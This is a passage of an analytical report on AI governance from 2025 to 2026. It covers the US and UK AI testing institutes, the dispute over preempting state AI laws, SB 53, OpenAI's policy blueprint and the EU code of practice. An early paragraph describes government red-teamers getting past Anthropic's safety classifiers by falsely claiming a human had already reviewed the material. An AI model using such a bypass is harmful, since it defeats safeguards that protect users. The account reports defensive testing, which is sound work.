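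Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covered similar work on its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that try to detect attempts to get harmful answers from Claude. Government testers found they could get past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguard system instead of just blocking it. Anthropic had given the testers unprotected models, internal documents and the filters' live scores. It also encouraged other developers to work with the institutes.

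The institutes got more access than many outside testers do, and their work led to changes in widely used products. But these are the companies' own accounts of successful cooperation. The testers had found faults in safeguards, which a company can usually fix without giving up a product. In these posts, neither company explains what would happen if an institute thought a model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed. Both describe the arrangement as voluntary, so the institute could only try to persuade the developer.

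The two governments justified the same cooperation differently. The UK's AI Security Institute said the work was meant to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks as well as to make products more secure. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) acknowledged the British role and presented the same tests as a way to protect American innovation, in line with Trump's AI Action Plan.

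### The network changes its name too

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the international network dropped "safety" from its name, as the UK and US institutes had already done, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* listed the same ten members, including the US, and announced that the UK would coordinate their work.

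The new name describes a narrower goal, which is to compare ways of measuring what AI systems can do. Members can agree on methods of measurement without agreeing about which risks matter or who should regulate them, and this may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. The network later met in Seoul and published a document on good practice in testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

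### New agreements and less publicity in 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect its new instructions. A spokesperson confirmed that those with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Of the six companies covered here, only Meta was absent from these announcements.

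Within days the notice had disappeared from CAISI's website. Gold reported for CNN in August, in *It feels like early COVID*, that the White House had asked for its removal because it conflicted with an executive order Trump was planning. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Secrecy is reasonable for a test that shows how to break into a power station, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the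 test. Classified results are also harder to share with a ten-member network than with one close ally.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because open findings helped American researchers and exposed weaknesses in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that the centre had no permanent director. The administration had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Khanna also wrote that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan required it to study.

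In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Some critics feared that findings would be altered or suppressed to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to Trump might bring the centre more money. By then the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost exactly the tasks the centre had in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the second renaming really was a change of label.

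The centre published some research after the June instruction, although the Associated Press also reported that it had stopped. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes later assessments of Chinese models, a guide to handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a joint assessment with the UK. The joint assessment found that the safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

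### Did the second step of oversight get weaker?

The US government changed its institute more than the UK government changed its own, but more companies were giving the US institute access in 2026 than in 2024.

| | US institute in 2024 | US centre in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Advance AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI | Test for security risks, support industry and resist foreign regulation |
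| Companies named as having agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published tests of named models | American models, before release and with the UK | Chinese models, one of them with the UK |
| International network | Founding member | Still a member at the December 2025 renaming |

The most important loss is the change in published tests. CAISI kept testing American models, but every assessment of a named model on NIST's list since June 2025 has been of a Chinese one. A foreign government or an ordinary user can therefore learn more from the US government about DeepSeek than about OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic filled part of the gap with their own accounts, but this lets the tested company choose what the public hears. The White House was no more open about its plans. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August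 2026 but had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, put the US centre's funding at about $15 million that year. The Associated Press figure of $10 million appears to leave out a government loan that *Transformer* counted. CNN put the centre's staff at roughly 30. The UK institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. These figures explain why the US centre struggled, but they all date from after the renaming, so they cannot show whether it caused a decline.

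The British institute also seems to have had more effect than CAISI, its American counterpart. *Transformer* noted that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK AISI and none found by CAISI. When the Commerce Department used export controls to take Mythos and Fable offline, CAISI, the department's own testing centre, had little influence on the decision. The UK institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* gives its mission as equipping "governments", in the plural, to understand the risks of advanced AI.

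The second step therefore survived the renamings, though in the US it became narrower and less public. The companies helped keep it going by continuing to provide models. This was also in their interest, because they got free expert help with security and kept the right to release what they liked. Their cooperation in 2025 is good evidence that they did not abandon every kind of international work on safety, but it does not show that they would have accepted inspection.

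The American centre's future still depends on who is president. In June 2026 a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's responsibilities into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the bill to let the centre do what it was already doing, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

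## What did the companies want in place of state AI laws?

Most frontier AI companies wanted one national law to replace state AI laws, but they disagreed about whether it had to be in place before state laws were blocked. In 2025 Microsoft and Meta supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, although Congress had no federal rules ready. Anthropic opposed the ban and backed a California safety law. OpenAI first asked for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 it proposed writing several state safety laws into federal law and then overriding state laws.

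The dispute over state laws bears on international oversight because OpenAI once presented national rules as a step towards global ones. In his 2023 written testimony, Altman listed US licensing first and licensing "on a global scale" last. In 2025 he and most of his competitors wanted a national rule mainly because it would displace state ones. A federal law could serve both purposes, since a country without its own law has little to offer in international negotiations. But a federal law that removed state duties and added none would give other countries nothing to copy.

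### Altman's second Senate hearing

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, the Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, asked Altman how harmful it would be if the US followed the EU and made developers get government approval in advance. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to Tech Policy Press. Two years earlier he had asked a different Senate committee for a licensing agency. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that a different party was now in power.

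Altman did reverse his position, but by less than the word "disastrous" suggests. Cruz had asked about a "heavy-handed" process, and Altman's explanation concerned limits on data, chips and products, not licences for the most dangerous systems. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He thought some policy was good, but "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid that it could go too far. Still, a licence is a form of advance approval, and Altman did not repeat to Cruz his 2023 position that systems approaching AGI, and only those, should need one.

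In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman was confident that AGI would arrive during Trump's term but, like Lehane in March, did not ask for licences or an international body. His main international proposal was OpenAI for Countries, a programme in which the company would help other governments build data centres and those governments would invest in American ones.

Altman was also the witness least enthusiastic about standards. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the US needed NIST to set them. Microsoft's Brad Smith said yes, as did the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He wanted the industry to work out the standards before a government body adopted them. He was therefore hesitant about even the domestic groundwork for shared standards, the first and weakest of the five steps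 of oversight.

Altman told Senator Cynthia Lummis that he found it hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with "50 different sets of regulation", and he asked for one light federal framework. Cruz ended the hearing by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" for states, or some other form of preemption. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period meant but said that one federal approach "sounds great to me". Smith was more definite that he wanted the federal government to be able to lead, especially on product safety and reviews before release.

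Smith also explained at the hearing why a national law might matter abroad. The US never passed a national privacy law, while Europe passed two, and most sizable American companies now follow the European rules at home because it is more efficient. He concluded that the US could not influence other countries' AI rules if it did nothing itself. His argument supports a federal law that sets rules for AI, which a pause on state laws would not do.

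### The ten-year moratorium

Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Under the Senate version, a state that regulated AI could instead lose federal grants for internet access. Neither version contained safety rules for frontier models.

The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and White House technology advisers also pushed for it. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Google and Amazon were also urging senators to pass it. In March Google had argued that federal law should govern frontier models, but the moratorium would have left them without specific rules at either the state or federal level.

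Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in a *New York Times* article in early June. He understood the worry about inconsistent state laws but called the ban "far too blunt an instrument", as quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so the assumptions behind the ban would be out of date long before it ended. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the country would get "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on.

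As an alternative, Amodei proposed a national transparency standard. Developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and explain how they planned to reduce the risks they found. In March, Anthropic had asked the government only to "encourage" such disclosure. Amodei also accepted that a national standard could supersede state laws, but only if the standard came first. He and the moratorium's supporters therefore disagreed more about when the federal government should override state laws than about whether it eventually should.

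Opposition came from both parties. Inside Privacy listed legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws and disliked the threat to internet grants. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about losing state laws that protect children and consumers. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the period to five years and exempted some laws, but she then abandoned the deal and, with Cantwell's support, proposed deleting the whole provision.

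On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to delete the moratorium. Cantwell said that Congress could not "just run over good state consumer protection laws", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She also hoped for a new federal framework, so the moratorium's opponents did not necessarily want to leave AI to the states for good. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because once the compromise had failed, senators who favoured the policy had little reason to defend it alone. Cruz himself voted to remove it.

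### The Action Plan and the letter to Newsom

Three weeks later the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which again tied federal money to state AI rules. It called for agencies that fund AI projects to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend, and to limit funding if those rules might make the spending less effective. The plan also acknowledged that states had a right to pass prudent laws that did not unduly restrict innovation. Anthropic welcomed much of the plan, including its support for infrastructure and safety testing, but repeated its objection to blocking state laws on catastrophic risks while the federal government failed to act.

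OpenAI turned to California, its home state, where legislators were considering a new frontier safety bill. On 11 August Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom with a proposal for "harmonizing" state rules with those of other democracies. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it did either of two things:

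- sign a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI had just announced it would sign;
- enter into a safety agreement with a relevant US agency, such as the testing agreement OpenAI already had with CAISI.

He also wanted the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that only large companies could afford to follow. He warned that a bad law could become the AI equivalent of the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that many people blame for slowing construction, and repeated his March argument about competition with China. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) put the number of state bills that year at 1,000.

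Lehane's proposal was partly sensible. Making a company write nearly the same safety report for two governments does not make anyone safer, and he was right that a state cannot run tests that depend on classified information. But the EU's code helps companies comply with a binding law, whereas a CAISI agreement was voluntary and gave the centre no power over a release. Under the CAISI route, a company could have satisfied a compulsory state law by signing an agreement it was free to leave. Lehane also required only that a company sign, and did not say what would happen if it then broke its promises.

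nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage" aimed at the bill then before the legislature. Lehane had used the same term against state laws in March. The critic's charge fits the CAISI route better than the European one. It is notable, though, that OpenAI was now citing foreign rules as a reason to avoid Californian ones. A company that rejected every kind of supervision from abroad would not have made that argument.

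### SB 53 and its supporters

The Californian bill was SB 53, by Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) released their final report on 17 June. It incorporated public comments on a March draft and was also meant to help policymakers in other states. Wiener drew on the report and replaced SB 1047's stricter demands with disclosure requirements.

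SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require a licence or let the state stop a release.

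Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September. It would have preferred a federal law but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for agreement in Washington. The youth-led campaign group Encode was among the bill's sponsors, while two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against it. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

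Lehane got a small part of what he had asked for. SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, and OpenAI praised this as a path towards harmonisation. But companies cannot avoid the law's other duties by signing an agreement with CAISI.

The signing also weakened two arguments the companies had made. Anthropic's support showed that at least one frontier developer thought it could accept a state safety law, and the law's duties were close to what several companies had promised voluntarily in Seoul. The law made part of an international promise legally binding, which was the second stage of the sequence OpenAI described in 2023, though a state had carried it out instead of a national government.

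### Campaign money

By then both sides were raising money for elections. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates), with more than $100 million in commitments. It campaigned for a single national approach to AI, and its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on frontier AI safety.

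Brockman was also one of three people who wrote OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority, the strongest proposal any company had made. The donation was personal, so it would be unfair to treat the group's programme as OpenAI's official policy, and someone can oppose state laws and still want a global inspectorate. But his donation did support a campaign against one of the few binding safety laws on offer.

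Meta set up its own groups to influence state elections, including one devoted to California. On the other side, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, created a network called Public First to support candidates who favoured AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political arm in February 2026. The companies' split over state laws had become a contest between groups funded by AI companies or people who ran them.

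The industry's campaign spending did not settle the dispute over state AI laws. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a review of the November 2026 midterms, *Transformer* judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well. It also thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races, so the results are better evidence of what the spending failed to achieve than of what voters wanted.

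### The December 2025 order

Republicans in Congress tried to revive preemption in the annual defence bill late in 2025 and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against what he considered excessive state regulation. Because a president cannot override state laws on his own, the order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal money for internet access.

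Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. It was to exempt some state laws, including those on child safety and on states' own purchases of AI. The order threatened states with lawsuits and loss of funds but repealed no state laws, and later that month New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act. Companies that disliked state rules now had the federal government's help in fighting them, but they still had no national standard to comply with instead.

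### OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI changed its offer substantially on 2 June 2026. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt nationally what the states had already developed. OpenAI wanted a federal law that built on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 and went further than they did. Companies would have to evaluate and reduce severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, hire an independent auditor every year, report serious incidents, guard their models against theft and protect whistleblowers. Those that did not would face enforceable consequences.

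OpenAI also wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it a larger budget, better-paid staff and classified computers. Once the centre was ready, the most capable models would have to be tested there before public release. Certified outside assessors would periodically make further checks, including on powerful models that companies used only internally. OpenAI worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better ones, and wanted the government to urgently find ways to measure it.

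| Subject | OpenAI's offer of March 2025 | OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Voluntary | Compulsory before release for the most capable models, once CAISI has the capacity |
| Power to stop a release | None | None; CAISI would only recommend changes |
| Public disclosure | None required | Safety frameworks, test findings and the company's response |
| Outside audits | None required | Yearly audits and periodic technical assessments |
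| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Duty to report |
| Liability | Protection for companies that joined | No blanket protection for severe harms |
| State laws overridden | Rules on frontier model security, for companies that joined | Rules on the same frontier risks, for all developers |
| Work with other governments | Infrastructure compact with allies | Shared ways to measure risk, through the network of testing institutes |

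The change in liability is the most surprising, because legal protection had been central to the March 2025 offer. Tech.co's *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations* quotes an interview from the time in which Lehane said part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff". In 2026 companies would still be free of state rules on frontier risks, but in return they would have mandatory federal duties.

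OpenAI still wanted Congress to override state safety laws and did not want the government to be able to block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline for testing a model, even because it had too few staff, the company could release the model without penalty. The blueprint was much stricter than the 2025 offer but weaker than the licence Altman had recommended in 2023.

OpenAI left several other subjects to the states, including the protection of young people, electricity and the environment. In August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of a California bill on children's safety and companion chatbots. By then it objected only to state rules on frontier safety, though in May 2025 Altman had complained about state regulation in general.

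The blueprint also partly reconnected national rules to global ones. OpenAI suggested that the network of testing institutes could develop methods for governments to check whether others were following agreed safeguards. In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that federal legislation would be a strong foundation for a US-led international framework. This returned to the order in Altman's 2023 testimony, with national rules first and global ones after, except that the US would lead the global arrangement.

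### Criticism of the blueprint

The most detailed criticism came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, which asked what it would take to make the plan work. Its main worry was that the country could lose its state laws before a federal system was working, because Congress can override them with a single sentence but building a testing programme takes years.

The institute also found that much of the plan depended on things nobody could yet measure or define. Experts have no agreed test for recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop such tests later, together with the companies it would be testing. OpenAI did not define "severe risk", although the evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all depend on it. A vague term can cause long delays. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years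 later the government had not settled which incidents companies must report.

A third problem was the deadline, because developers could release a model if CAISI ran out of time. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the centre's staffing, which was still small. The institute also questioned OpenAI's plan to build a private industry of certified assessors. Because there were only about five frontier labs to assess, it thought the government might do the work faster and more independently.

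The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quoted a commentator who found it unclear what should happen if CAISI, or a company's own tests, suggested that a model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI relied partly on publicity, since the developer would have to disclose what the evaluators found and how it had responded. If a company ignored a serious warning, its customers, its insurers and any court that later heard a claim against it could see that it had. This would put pressure on companies, but it works best against harms that a court can remedy afterwards, and the blueprint was mainly about harms that a court could not remedy. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release.

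The warning about timing applies most strongly to the testing programme, since several of the other duties already work without CAISI. California requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Congress could copy those requirements into a law that took effect at once. That would make the gap much smaller, but states would still lose the ability to add new protections while the testing programme was being built.

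### Where federal legislation stands

By early December 2026, Congress had neither passed a national frontier safety law nor overridden state AI laws, though it had several proposals to consider. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers.

In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Lehane called it a productive step and thought many of its provisions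 deserved support. The time limit is an improvement on the 2025 moratorium, because Congress would have to justify overriding the states again once it expired. But three years is a long time if AI develops as fast as Amodei and OpenAI expect.

By September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would let the government block unsafe models and place a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. It would also override state AI laws. The power to block models went further than OpenAI's blueprint and was closer to what Altman had advised in 2023.

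Neither draft moved quickly. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but did not see a quick way to pass a law. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026), at the end of September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a weak one on electricity costs. Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thought a federal standard and tougher oversight had become possible. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

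### One rule, or none for a while

The case for preemption is stronger for frontier models than for most other products. A developer trains a model once and then sells access to it everywhere, so it cannot easily make a version for California with different safeguards. The strictest large state would in practice set the rules for the whole country, and people elsewhere could not vote out its legislators. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon also requires secrets that the federal government would never share with 50 legislatures. Lehane argued in July 2026 that states should not be making national security decisions for everyone else.

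A national law would also help internationally. Only the federal government can make treaties, and it could more easily promise other countries that American developers will follow certain rules if those rules were already in American law. Without a national law, American companies can end up following rules written elsewhere, as they did with Europe's privacy rules in Smith's example.

These are good reasons to pass a federal law, but weaker reasons to remove state laws. CAISI can run classified tests while California requires companies to publish their safety plans, and the two do not conflict. The patchwork that Altman feared has also not appeared in frontier safety. According to OpenAI, California, New York and Illinois passed laws with the same core requirements. Lehane described this as a de facto national standard, which a company can meet without writing 50 different safety plans.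 His worry that later laws might diverge is reasonable, but companies do not face that problem yet.

The strongest argument against preemption is that the 2025 moratorium, had it passed, would probably have stopped states from enforcing the laws on which OpenAI modeled its blueprint a year later. Congress had written nothing comparable, so it would have had no "emerging consensus" to adopt. States were useful because they could act while Congress was deadlocked, and preemption would take that ability away when Congress had repeatedly failed to agree on a replacement.

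Congress could meet most of this objection by making each state duty expire only when an equivalent federal duty was in force. Amodei's 2025 article suggested a similar order, with a national standard first and preemption afterwards. OpenAI's blueprint would preempt state laws once a federal framework is "in place", but OpenAI did not make clear whether that means when Congress passes the law or when CAISI can carry it out.

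## Which calls for international oversight continued through 2025?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, kept calling for international rules in 2025, and in November OpenAI asked whether the whole field should slow down. Five of the six companies signed at least part of a European code of practice backed by a binding law. Some of their employees asked governments for an enforceable global agreement. In none of these cases did a company ask for a global agency that could inspect developers.

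### Hassabis and the CERN model

At the Paris summit in February, Hassabis said that rules to control AI are effective only if most nations agree to them, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). "But it has to be international," he said, because otherwise nations would compete. He had no specific plan for reaching such an agreement, and he took the world's record on climate change as a bad sign. That same week his boss, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that the biggest risk could be missing out.

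In April 2025, Perrigo asked Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, what kept him up at night (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, 2025). Hassabis said he worried about international standards and cooperation, between companies and researchers as well as countries, in the last steps before AGI. He thought AGI might be five to ten years away. He wanted the standards to cover how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how people use them, because a system built anywhere can affect people everywhere. A month earlier, Google had made a narrower request to the White House, for common standards with "aligned countries".

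Hassabis did not reject the policies that other executives were promoting against China. In *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025), he called American export controls on chips "fine", but he wanted to avoid choices that "end up in an antagonistic kind of situation". He also defended Google's decision to drop its promise not to work on weapons, arguing that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted any more. He differed from Amodei and Lehane mainly in thinking that the US would still need an agreement with China.

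Hassabis was most specific in July, when the podcast host Lex Fridman asked him whether governments would start something like the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Hassabis thought that would be very dangerous. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he hoped for something "more like a CERN project", if one proved necessary, in which the world's best researchers would complete the final steps together and make sure the result was safe before anyone deployed it. Later, discussing the misuse of AI, he said that "at least" China and the US might have to agree on some basic standards. He admitted that cooperation looked difficult in the political climate, and suggested that scientists could at least stay in touch.

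Hassabis's proposal for an AI version of CERN had become more ambitious since 2023. That year he wanted a joint centre for research on AI safety, which could have worked alongside companies that went on building whatever they liked. The project he described to Fridman would finish building AGI itself. It resembles the single government-backed project that OpenAI suggested in 2023, and Google would give up far more by joining it than by accepting inspections. But CERN has no power over physicists who work elsewhere, and a project modelled on it would be one more competitor, though a careful one, unless someone stopped outside developers from racing ahead or at least monitored them.

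The evidence that Hassabis still wanted an agency like the IAEA in 2025 is second-hand. In April, DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) reported that he was calling for both a CERN-style research hub and an oversight body like the IAEA. In the Axios and TIME interviews, he spoke of standards and cooperation but named neither institution. It is safe to conclude that he kept asking for international rules and, by July, for a joint project, but it is less certain that he was still pressing for inspectors. A year later, he proposed a US-led standards body to which companies would at first show their models voluntarily, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

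Google's policy documents from early 2025 do not propose a CERN or an IAEA for AI. Hassabis did not commit the company to either in his interviews, and he never said that Google would hand its most advanced work to a joint project. But he runs the laboratory that would have to hand over that work, and he kept raising the subject when few others in his position did.

### OpenAI's November post

OpenAI spent most of 2025 telling governments that the US must win a race, but in November its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and said that nobody should deploy one without being able to control it. The company estimated that existing systems were closer to 80% of the way to an AI researcher than to 20%. Lehane had not mentioned slowing down in his March submission to the White House, but OpenAI now hoped that safety research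 would inform "global decisions, like whether the whole field should slow development" as AI approached recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI's recommendations on oversight depend on which of two views of AI is right. The first is that AI is a "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet, so society will have time to adapt and ordinary policy should work. OpenAI thought this view fit AI at roughly its 2025 level. It therefore recommended minimal new regulation for most developers and almost all uses of such systems, and opposed having 50 different sets of state rules.

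The other possibility is that superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt. OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much in that case. It expected that developers would probably need close ties with several national governments, including their safety institutes, so that they could coordinate on matters like bioterrorism and self-improving AI. OpenAI wanted accountability to public institutions but left open how to achieve it.

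Cooperation among testing institutes is the second of the five steps of oversight. OpenAI also wanted the leading labs to agree on shared safety principles, pass on what they learned about new risks and find ways to reduce the pressure to race, which belongs to the first step. It compared such standards to building codes and fire standards. But OpenAI was proposing an agreement among the labs themselves, while a building code protects people largely because a city can inspect buildings and refuse permits.

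The post resembles OpenAI's 2023 proposal more than its softer wording suggests. In both, the company exempted the systems it was then selling and reserved special treatment for superintelligence. But the 2023 proposal included an authority with a right to inspect, and the post replaced it with institutes that companies could leave. A decision to slow the whole field still belongs to the fifth step, because someone would have to make it and then check that every developer, including those in China, had complied. OpenAI did not suggest who could do either. The post is therefore good evidence that OpenAI still took the problem seriously, but not that it still supported an authority with a right to inspect.

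### The European code of practice

The strongest foreign supervision the companies accepted in 2025 came from the European Union. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in Europe, no matter where the developer is based, and its duties for those models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission, the EU's executive, released a code that explains how companies can meet those duties.

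Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and prove their compliance in some other way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

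Those developers promise to assess and reduce severe risks, and to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own tests. The two main exceptions to outside evaluation are when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and when the developer looks for suitable evaluators but cannot find any. The developer, rather than a government, chooses the evaluators, much as a company hires its own auditor.

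The EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act as adopted delayed enforcement until August 2026, so companies that signed the EU's code of practice in 2025 had a year to prepare.

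The EU's system counts as international oversight under the definition used here because twenty-seven states set up the supervising body, none of the six companies has its headquarters in any of them, and officials have a legal right to look inside a model. That is the fourth step, with some of the fifth. The system is still much narrower than what OpenAI proposed in 2023. The EU can keep a model out of Europe, but it cannot stop an American company from training the model in Texas and selling it everywhere else. A developer that finds the rules intolerable can leave Europe, as Altman briefly suggested in May 2023 that OpenAI might do.

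Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. OpenAI (2026) later described itself as the first US company to do so. Google's Kent Walker signed while complaining that the code departed from EU copyright law, might slow approvals and could expose trade secrets, according to The AI Track's *26 Tech Firms Back EU AI Code as Enforcement Begins*. Google signed even though it had asked Washington four months earlier to combat "restrictive foreign AI barriers", which evidently included European rules.

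Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said on 18 July that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). He argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the AI Act required. The refusal fits both Meta's scepticism in 2023 and its practice of giving its models away.

xAI took a middle course that is more surprising. On 31 July it announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter and no other, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Commits to EU's AI Act Safety Chapter* (2025). It would have to satisfy the EU on transparency and copyright by other means. If xAI's main objection had been to foreigners judging the safety of its models, it would have left out the safety chapter.

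The signatures do not necessarily show support for international oversight. The law applied to every company that sold models in Europe, so companies could choose only how to comply, and a firm might have signed simply because that was cheaper. Still, Meta's refusal showed that a large developer could decline to sign, and the companies that did sign publicly accepted safety duties that foreign officials would help interpret. OpenAI also used the code in the United States, in Lehane's August letter to Newsom.

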